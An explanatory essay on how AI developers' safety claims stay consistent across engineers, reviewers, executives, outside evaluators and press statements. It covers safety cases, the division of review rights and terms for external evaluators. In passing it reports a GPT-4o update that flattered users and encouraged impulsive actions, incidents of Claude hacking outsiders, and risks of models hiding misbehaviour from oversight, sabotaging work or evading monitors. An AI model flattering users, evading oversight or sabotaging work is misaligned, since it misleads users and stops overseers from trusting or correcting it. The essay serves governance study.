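# Consistency of safety claims across an AI developer's internal teams, external evaluators and public statements

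## Who makes safety claims about an AI model, and in which documents

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test their models for dangerous abilities and then state publicly how safe they judge them to be. A safety claim is a statement that a named AI system poses no more than a stated level of risk in a named setting, or that a named safeguard works. Claims about the same model come from the engineers who ran the tests, the colleagues who checked them, the executives who approved the release, outside evaluators, government testers and press officers. These people write at different times and for different readers, and they have not all seen the same evidence. Their claims are consistent if they could all be true at once.

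### Safety cases

Some developers now set out their claims as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers have since adopted them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases for its own models.

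Suppose a developer offers a model called Larch through a public chat service. The top-level claim, which is the main conclusion of the safety case, is that Larch gives novices using that service no significant help towards a biological weapon. Two narrower subclaims support it: a filter blocks nearly all requests for dangerous biological help, and staff suspend accounts that keep making them. The evidence for the first is a test in which engineers sent the filter dangerous requests and counted how many it stopped. The evidence for the second is a log of past suspensions.

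None of this establishes the top-level claim without an argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim under investigation. In the Larch case, the rule is that a novice needs many correct answers in a row to build a weapon, so someone who rarely gets past the filter and soon loses the account will not collect enough of them. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example that skips this step, placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

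A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in the case. For example, if some of Larch's traffic never passes through the filter, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the top-level claim.

Real cases are much larger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight numbered claims on misalignment alone, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, rests on four subclaims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the company actually used and its alignment tests. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. A reader's guide, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies it as the most important claim. An error in Claim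 1 would weaken many later claims, because they count the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, and that evidence is weak if a model could have hidden the misbehaviour.

### The people who judge a model

A review body is any team, committee, board or outside organisation whose job is to judge a safety claim. Review usually starts with the people closest to the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and the company then asks other staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Some developers also have standing internal reviewers, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company and recommends the safeguards a model needs.

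Executives decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, these are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for the company's scaling policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Executives can therefore release a model over a reviewer's objection without anyone breaking a rule.

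A board oversees the executives, and Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic's board and the Trust normally receive the risk report, along with the internal feedback, after the executives have approved it. The company needs their explicit approval when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. These bodies seldom publish under their own names, though the Trust contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

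External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its arguments. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, does both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three jobs for external evaluators: checking the developer's own assessment, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator that has only supplied expertise has not confirmed any of the developer's safety claims. Governments also have evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, which made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and whose researchers have since published templates for them.

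In an early exercise at Anthropic, several of these bodies assessed the same risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. The stress-testing team and METR each saw evidence that was not in the report and wrote a separate review. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the risk level but doubted parts of its argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published all three documents without waiting for agreement.

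### The documents

A safety framework, which comes before any particular model, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and lawmakers have begun to base reporting duties on these frameworks. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Much of the later argument about a model is over whether it has crossed one of these thresholds.

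Test results go first into logs and internal memos, which outsiders almost never see. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Even a long system card can leave readers unsure how the developer got its results. The details can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A risk report covers more and appears less often. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a stated date and some that only staff use, and gives the company's view of the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. The company removes confidential material from the public version, but at least 200 employees can read the full report. A risk report also makes a weaker claim than a safety case. Bowman and colleagues chose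 the name because they were describing the level of risk as they found it, rather than arguing that the company had met a level fixed in advance.

An external evaluator's report depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer, and good reports begin by stating its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions.

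Developers produce other documents because the law requires them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the disclosure document for investors that a company files when it wants to sell shares to the American public. Lawyers write much of this material and use words such as "catastrophic" as a statute defines them.

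Safety claims also appear in interviews, posts and letters, which are short, reach the most people and are easy to get wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that cites a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

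### One test result on its way to the press

Suppose Larch's engineers test the filter in June, and the developer releases a slightly later build of the model in July. The result and the sentences below are invented.

| Document | What it contains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's log | "3 June build, filter version 4. 200 direct requests in English, one message each. 194 blocked: 97%, 95% interval 94 to 99." | Nothing yet |
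| Internal memo | "On the June build the filter blocked 97% of 200 direct English requests." | The interval, the filter version, the single-message format |
| System card | "In testing, our filter blocked 97% of dangerous biology requests." | The build, the language, the number and directness of the requests |
| Risk report | "Our filter blocks nearly all dangerous biology requests." | The figure, and the fact that it came from a test |
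| Interview | "Our models block dangerous biology requests." | Any chance of failure, and which model |

Each writer shortened a sentence for readers with less time, and none of them meant to mislead. But the spokesperson's sentence is false, because six of the 200 requests got through. The system card's figure is for a build that no customer uses. The engineers never tested disguised requests or a request spread over twenty messages, and readers of the documents that followed the memo can't tell that. The wording also changed from "blocked" in the system card to "blocks" in the risk report, which presents one afternoon's result as a permanent property of the filter.

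Real safety claims can also lose their uncertainty when they are repeated. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that one upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. A day later, eWeek ran the headline *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), which omitted both hedges and referred to several models instead of one. OpenAI did not write that headline, but uncertainty can also disappear between two versions of a company's own report, as Brinsa found in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) when comparing Anthropic's public and private wording on how fast its research is accelerating.

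### Contradiction, difference of scope, omission

People call many kinds of mismatch inconsistent, and some are much more serious than others. Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true. The Larch log and the Larch interview contradict each other, so one of them has to be corrected.

Two safety claims differ in scope when they seem to conflict but can both be true, because they concern different models, settings, dates or definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a footnote explains that the company deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Anthropic could therefore correctly report a negligible catastrophic risk in one document and a material one in another. Thresholds also change. In May 2026 Anthropic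 (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now requires that a model can substitute for scarce human experts, so "below the threshold" refers to a different threshold in August than it did in February. Readers often take such differences for dishonesty. They are usually harmless when the definition and date appear next to each claim, though a company can also use them to excuse real inconsistencies.

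A document that leaves out something another document contains may mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on them, affecting 133 million exchanges, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A Russian account, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), attributes this to an internal setting meant only for staff. The setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any monitoring system. The company's February report had not treated those platforms as a source of risk.

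Anthropic did not know about the gap until April, so it could not have disclosed it in February. That is more relevant to judging Anthropic's honesty than to judging the February report, which had the same weakness as the Larch case, in that some traffic never went through the filter. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clear malicious use, but it conceded that finding the gap made other unknown problems more likely. It also retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". If the two ratings cover the same months, they contradict each other, and the later one replaces the earlier.

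### Why outsiders compare the claims

People outside the company can seldom settle such questions from the evidence, because the company holds most of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. After METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a post that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check (reproduced by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Investors, regulators and users can therefore do little more than check whether the people who have examined the evidence agree.

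Comparing a developer's safety claims with external evaluators' findings is a rough test of those claims. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the August report to go on when they reviewed it, so where they agreed with it, they could vouch for its reasoning but not for the underlying data. New testing provides more evidence if evaluators have time for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release. The agreement had been for five, and a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators have no common technical standards and design their studies differently, which makes their results difficult to compare. Two evaluators may therefore reach different answers about a model without either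 having made a mistake.

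## Dividing review authority inside the company

Reviewers can also disagree because they were answering different questions. A developer can prevent some of these disagreements by deciding who judges what before the review begins. Executives can't check every test, so they grant a review body delegated review authority, the right to reach its own judgement on a defined question. The executives remain responsible for the outcome, but they can no longer tell the reviewers what to find.

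### One question, one body, one owner

"Is Larch safe?" is too broad a question to delegate. Biologists, security engineers and lawyers would each answer a different part of it, and each group could present its part as the whole answer. A better question would be "Does the filter block nearly all dangerous biology requests to the build we are about to release, on every route people use to reach it?" One team can answer that and work out what evidence it needs.

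Each question should go to one review body, and each resulting claim should have one owner, a named person who keeps it accurate. Most of the owner's work comes after the review. When Larch's developer ships a new build in July, the owner of the filter claim must have the filter tested again or withdraw the claim. A spokesperson who wants to say that the company's models block dangerous requests should ask the owner. Nobody had this job in the Larch example, so nobody checked the claim against the engineers' log as each writer shortened the previous writer's sentence.

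The owner of a claim should be an individual, because members of a team can each assume that a colleague has made the correction. The owner should also stay off the review body, since someone whose name is on a claim has a reason to want it to pass review.

The company should write the delegation down. The document should state the question, the evidence reviewers may see, their right to ask for more, the date the answer is due and the changes that would make the answer out of date. OpenAI already does something like the last of these under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. For Larch, those conditions would include a new build and any new route to the model. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months on a route that nobody was watching, and a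 reviewer who had to list every route would have had a better chance of finding it.

### Five rights

Review involves five separate rights, and a company should decide who holds each one.

- The right to write the case. The holder chooses the argument and gathers the evidence. For Larch, this would be the team that built the filter.
- The right to challenge it. The holder sees the same evidence as the writers, looks for defeaters and receives a written answer to each one. An invitation to comment is weaker, because the writers can ignore comments.
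- The right to decide on it. The holder accepts or rejects the case and determines what happens to the model.
- The right to appeal the decision. A challenger who loses can take the matter to someone who did not make the decision and who has the power to delay or reverse it.
- The right to approve what the company publishes. The holder settles the wording and the redactions, which are removals of confidential material.

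A small developer without enough people for five groups should first separate those who write safety claims from those who challenge them, because a mistake that no one notices can't be appealed or published honestly.

### Two rights in one place, and one right in two

A team that reviews its own safety case will tend to miss its own assumptions. Larch's engineers believed that all traffic passed through the filter, so they tested the filter by sending requests to it. If they had also reviewed the test, they would have judged it sound.

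Reviewers who both challenge risk ratings and decide on releases have to consider customers, revenue and competitors as well as risk. If they think a moderate risk is worth taking, they may be tempted to call it low, and readers then can't tell how much of the rating is based on evidence and how much on a judgement about benefits. If different people hold the two roles, the record can show that the risk was moderate and that the company released the model anyway. Combining the roles gives reviewers a veto, so executives can't ignore them as they could an adviser. A right of appeal to a body that can stop the release provides much of the same protection without requiring reviewers to weigh the company's revenue.

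An executive who hears appeals against their own decisions will usually uphold those decisions. An executive who both decides on a release and approves what the company publishes can release a model over a reviewer's objection and then leave the objection out of the public report. Companies can hardly avoid combining these roles entirely, since executives speak for them, so other people need to see the full text and be free to complain about what is missing.

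When two bodies hold the same review right, each may assume that the other has done the checking. If both check and reach different answers, the company can quote the more convenient one. Sharing the right is safer when a release needs both bodies to agree. Two bodies can also challenge the same case if the company has to keep both answers, as Anthropic did when it published METR's and its own stress-testing team's reviews of its pilot sabotage report.

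### How four developers divide the rights

The table below compares the arrangements in the developers' own policies. The Google DeepMind and Microsoft columns draw on the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Subject experts draft the risk report | Staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff prepare a safety case; no named author | Staff assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it |
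| Challenge | Other staff give feedback; outside reviewers in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | No named body | Internal audit, under general company rules |
| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust in some cases | Company leadership | An unnamed governance body | Designated senior executives or their delegates |
| Appeal | Staff can report breaches of the policy; the Trust can require outside review | The board's safety committee can delay a release | None described | Staff can report concerns through general company channels |
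| Approve publication | No named approver; at least 200 staff see the full report | No named approver | No named approver | No named approver |

Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports of violations. Those reports could concern the officer's own decisions. The company has partly addressed this conflict by letting staff report anonymously and go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the people who can receive it. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

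This route is for breaches of the policy. A reviewer who thinks a risk is moderate when the report calls it low has not found a breach, and the policy has no similar way to appeal the rating itself. It also has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer, who make the final determination together, disagree.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to require an external review of all or part of a risk report is the closest thing to an appeal on substance. Anthropic added this power in April 2026, along with the Trust's right to approve the reviewers. It is a real check on the executives, who can't refuse the review or choose a friendly reviewer on their own. But the review may come late, because the executives have normally approved a report before the Trust sees it. Outside reviewers then have about 30 days to comment, and the policy doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime.

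Anthropic must also commission an external review, without any request, when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the first condition as a very high bar. The second is easier to meet, since the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each judge a report significantly redacted. The arrangement works because any of them can trigger a review and none can block it. It would be much less safe if each could declare a review unnecessary.

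Anthropic circulates the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions hide something important. But none of them is assigned to make this comparison, so each can assume that someone else has done it. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed the steps in its policy but not whether the company's conclusions were right.

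OpenAI defines its adviser's role more clearly than Anthropic does and has a stronger board committee. Its Safety Advisory Group has a standing duty to review the evidence and make recommendations, whereas Anthropic asks for feedback each time. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, the board's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, when it became an independent oversight committee led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. That power would protect reviewers only if their objections reached the committee.

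In November 2026 OpenAI described a review process with three stages: research in sealed test environments, use by staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This is better than a single review before release, because a model can do harm while only employees are using it. OpenAI also said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear which decisions the two bodies will see.

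The process now also covers training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November the company required every research job that runs a model as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system checks whether each job is still authorised and can cut off its access to the model. Linking an approval to a particular job is good practice because it stops people from quietly reusing the approval for different work. Its value still depends on who gives the approval, and Raj does not say who that is.

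OpenAI's column may soon need changing because the company announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

### What twelve companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, for a practice the framework never mentions, to 100%. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

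Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Three scored 25% for roughly similar roles, and Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, which means having staff who independently check whether the company's controls work. Microsoft had the highest audit score, 50%, but the researchers could not tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that people had followed procedure.

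Companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring 50% or more. Most have therefore written down how they will make this decision, but few have written down who will check it. However, OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for a risk committee whose members its framework lists by job title. A company that copied the best governance provision on every criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

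These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and their actual practices may be better or worse. The researchers did not assess whether a promised process was any good, and they acknowledged that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. The zeros are still informative, because an outsider can't hold a company to an audit it never promised.

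The researchers also could not tell whether Anthropic's officer belongs to the first or second "line". In risk management, the first line makes decisions and owns the risks, and the second line advises and challenges the first. The current policy still gives the officer both kinds of work, approving deployments and overseeing whether the company follows its own rules.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of what happened, is unusually frank about the decision to release the update.

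OpenAI's update scored well on standard evaluations, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

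The testers could comment on the update but had no right to challenge it. Nobody had to find out what they meant by "off" before the launch, though a day of follow-up might have turned that impression into a specific defeater, such as "the model agrees with users who are plainly wrong". Many people examined the update, and each could correctly report that it had passed their own test, but no review body was responsible for checking whether the model told people what they wanted to hear.

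OpenAI said afterwards that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. This makes someone responsible for judging behaviour, which the earlier process lacked, and lets testers' impressions stop a launch. The company must still decide how strong those impressions have to be. Testers presumably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, though OpenAI did not report how often that happens. If a launch were blocked whenever one tester felt uneasy, people would soon ignore the rule or testers would stop raising doubts. Requiring someone to investigate and answer each concern within a fixed time would be more practical.

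The episode is a limited guide to catastrophic risk because OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. Withdrawing a model would not eliminate a biological weapon that someone had already built with its help. OpenAI also provided the only detailed account, in which it wrote "we decided" without identifying who made the decision.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a much graver example of delegated review. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor.

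The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers. For the 737 MAX, Boeing chose some of its own employees to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Their job was to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing employees therefore helped both to make the case for the aircraft and to judge it.

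The US House transportation committee concluded in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that having Boeing employees represent the FAA created inherent conflicts of interest. One of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about how it would respond to faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them fully, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. MCAS's repeated activation and its response to faulty sensor data both contributed to the crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

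The FAA also did not keep itself informed about the work it had delegated. Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it could operate at low speeds and move the aircraft's tail surface much further. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

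Reviewers at an AI developer need to be able to report directly to the body that gave them their authority, such as the board, so that a project manager can't dismiss a concern before that body hears it. Their authority should lapse when the system changes materially, and the body that granted it should then reconsider it. That body also needs enough expertise to understand the safety case, because otherwise it has handed over the decision as well as the review.

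The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, including over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Better rules for Boeing's own reviewers would not have fixed this, since appealing to an outside authority does little good if that authority defers to the company. In December 2020 Congress tightened the system, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose to represent the agency. The Trust's right to approve Anthropic's external reviewers is a similar check on a smaller scale, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

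The comparison with AI is limited. The FAA had legal authority to certify the aircraft and delegated some of it to Boeing. In most internal AI reviews, the developer holds the authority, delegates it to its own staff and can take it back. Boeing's engineers also worked to established standards, including a rule that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must be extremely improbable, usually interpreted as less than one in a billion flight hours. AI reviewers have no comparable figure for most of the risks they assess, so two honest reviewers can disagree about the standard as well as the evidence. The 737 MAX case shows how delegation can fail even under well-established standards, but it offers much less guidance on how an AI developer should set them.

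## Agreeing terms with outside evaluators

A developer's own reviewers get their authority from its executives or board, but an outside evaluator has only the rights in its contract. Anyone can test a model once it is public, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that the nonprofit carried out without the companies' involvement. To see unreleased models, training data or monitoring records, however, an evaluator has to accept the developer's conditions on what it examines and publishes.

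These conditions largely determine whether an evaluator can come to disagree with the developer, and whether anyone else finds out. Suppose Larch's developer asks an evaluator to check the biology filter, and the contract covers only direct requests in English. The evaluator will probably get a result close to the engineers' 97%, and the two organisations will then agree about the filter even though neither has tried a disguised request. If the contract covers disguised requests but lets the developer veto publication, the evaluator might find that half of them get through but be unable to tell anyone, so readers would again see no disagreement.

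### What the evaluator may examine

A narrow question is quicker to answer and easier to answer firmly, but a broad one can help the evaluator find problems that the developer never thought to ask about. In October 2026 METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment inside AI developers. A month later OpenAI announced that METR would study misaligned behaviour in one training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. A narrow scope does little harm if everyone keeps describing it as narrow. OpenAI could fairly say that METR examined one run, but not that METR had assessed the alignment of its models.

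The questions chosen for an evaluation can also leave out a whole subject. None of the four assessments that OpenAI announced in November covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, though thezvi considers checking this the main job of an outside evaluator.

The contract should also name the model versions, or the evaluator may spend weeks on a build the developer has stopped using. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to provide their most capable internal model at the time, along with its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR assessed the companies over a single month, whether or not they released anything. This approach covers models that only staff use, which a test before public release can miss. The findings go out of date quickly, though, and METR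 expected that AI agents running without permission could become substantially harder to stop within months.

Evaluators can seldom list in advance all the data they will need, so they should be able to ask for more as questions come up. The developer should have to explain each refusal in writing. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, allows the company to withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also agreed not to hide data merely because they might be unfavourable. Apollo would struggle to check that promise because it can't see what OpenAI withholds.

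Access to employees is more contentious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But none of its assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

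An approved list of employees whom evaluators may interview makes it less likely that someone will accidentally reveal a trade secret, but it also lets the company leave out, perhaps unintentionally, the one engineer who knows about a problem. Even employees on the list may be reluctant to talk. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, after investigating what they had shared with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful with outsiders, so a contract should state clearly what employees may tell an evaluator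 without risking their jobs.

Developers have been more willing to let evaluators choose their own methods. In November 2025 OpenAI described its outside testing as open-ended work in which other teams apply their own methods, and METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the run it is studying. A developer gives up little by allowing this once it has fixed the scope and the data. It should still be able to comment on the method, because its engineers may know that a test is broken, but an evaluator that adopted the developer's method would probably repeat the developer's mistakes.

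### What the evaluator may publish

Most developers want to see a draft of the evaluator's report, and this helps the evaluator too, because the company's staff can catch factual errors. While reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR sent the company a list of disagreements in March and a full draft in April. Anthropic then planned some corrections to its report. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of the planned corrections. It explained the differences in an appendix to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If METR had quietly deleted the criticisms that Anthropic accepted, readers would have thought the original report was better than it was.

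The developer should use this stage to correct facts and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a week's notice of the text, told them it was not asking for approval, and made minor edits in response.

Redaction is harder to limit, because developers have secrets that they are entitled to keep, but a contract can define the categories in advance. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR does this, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to redact "confidential information", which could cover almost anything inside a company. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR applied a useful set of tests to the redactions in Anthropic's own text: how much the company had removed, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the missing material affected any point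 on which METR disagreed. METR found all five redactions broadly reasonable, though one passage Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive. The last test matters most for someone comparing safety claims, because the amount of text removed doesn't show whether a conflict is hidden, and removing a single number can be enough to hide one.

A veto lets the developer suppress the whole report. It also makes published reports less credible, since readers can't know whether the developer would have blocked a less favourable one. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of its February report but didn't use it. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

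Delay can be justified when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, finished testing OpenAI's internal monitoring on 11 August 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The contract should still set a latest publication date, because a report published after the model's release is of little use to anyone deciding whether the release was safe.

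The same exercise had a worse restriction. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any such removal. If a subject is missing from the summary, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing or OpenAI cut it. A developer gives up very little by letting evaluators disclose limits on their work, since "OpenAI declined to give us the logs for May" reveals nothing about the logs. An evaluator should insist on this right even if it has to concede others.

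Withdrawal terms are easy to overlook when negotiating. Any company in METR's Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without public disclosure, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. This option may have persuaded nervous companies to take part, and all four stayed. But if one had left after a bad result, the report would have covered three companies without mentioning the fourth. A fairer clause would let a company leave but allow the evaluator to disclose when it left.

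### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main worry is that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. A detailed description of how a model works could save a competitor months of research. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing precautions with evaluators, such as having employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic also argues that malicious actors could use some of its safety information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

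Evaluators can have security problems too. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of the nonprofit's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. It tries to reduce the damage from any leak by limiting how many people know each secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

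Evaluators object that they often need evidence that a company keeps secret. One example is a model's architecture, or internal design. The three researchers OpenAI fired had warned inside the company that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator that can't learn about the architecture can't say much about this risk. Anthropic's otherwise generous agreement with METR also excludes architecture, because the company considers it especially likely to leak.

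Fear of leaks is a better reason for restricting what evaluators take away or publish than for restricting what they see. In the monitoring exercise, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood staff devices that never left the premises and had someone accompany the staff on site. Evaluators will still remember what they saw, so some risk remains, and a company could reasonably keep a few designs off limits if the evaluator is free to say what it wasn't shown. A ban on working for two developers at once would do much more harm if it applied to whole organisations, because METR could not work with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and few other groups have its experience.

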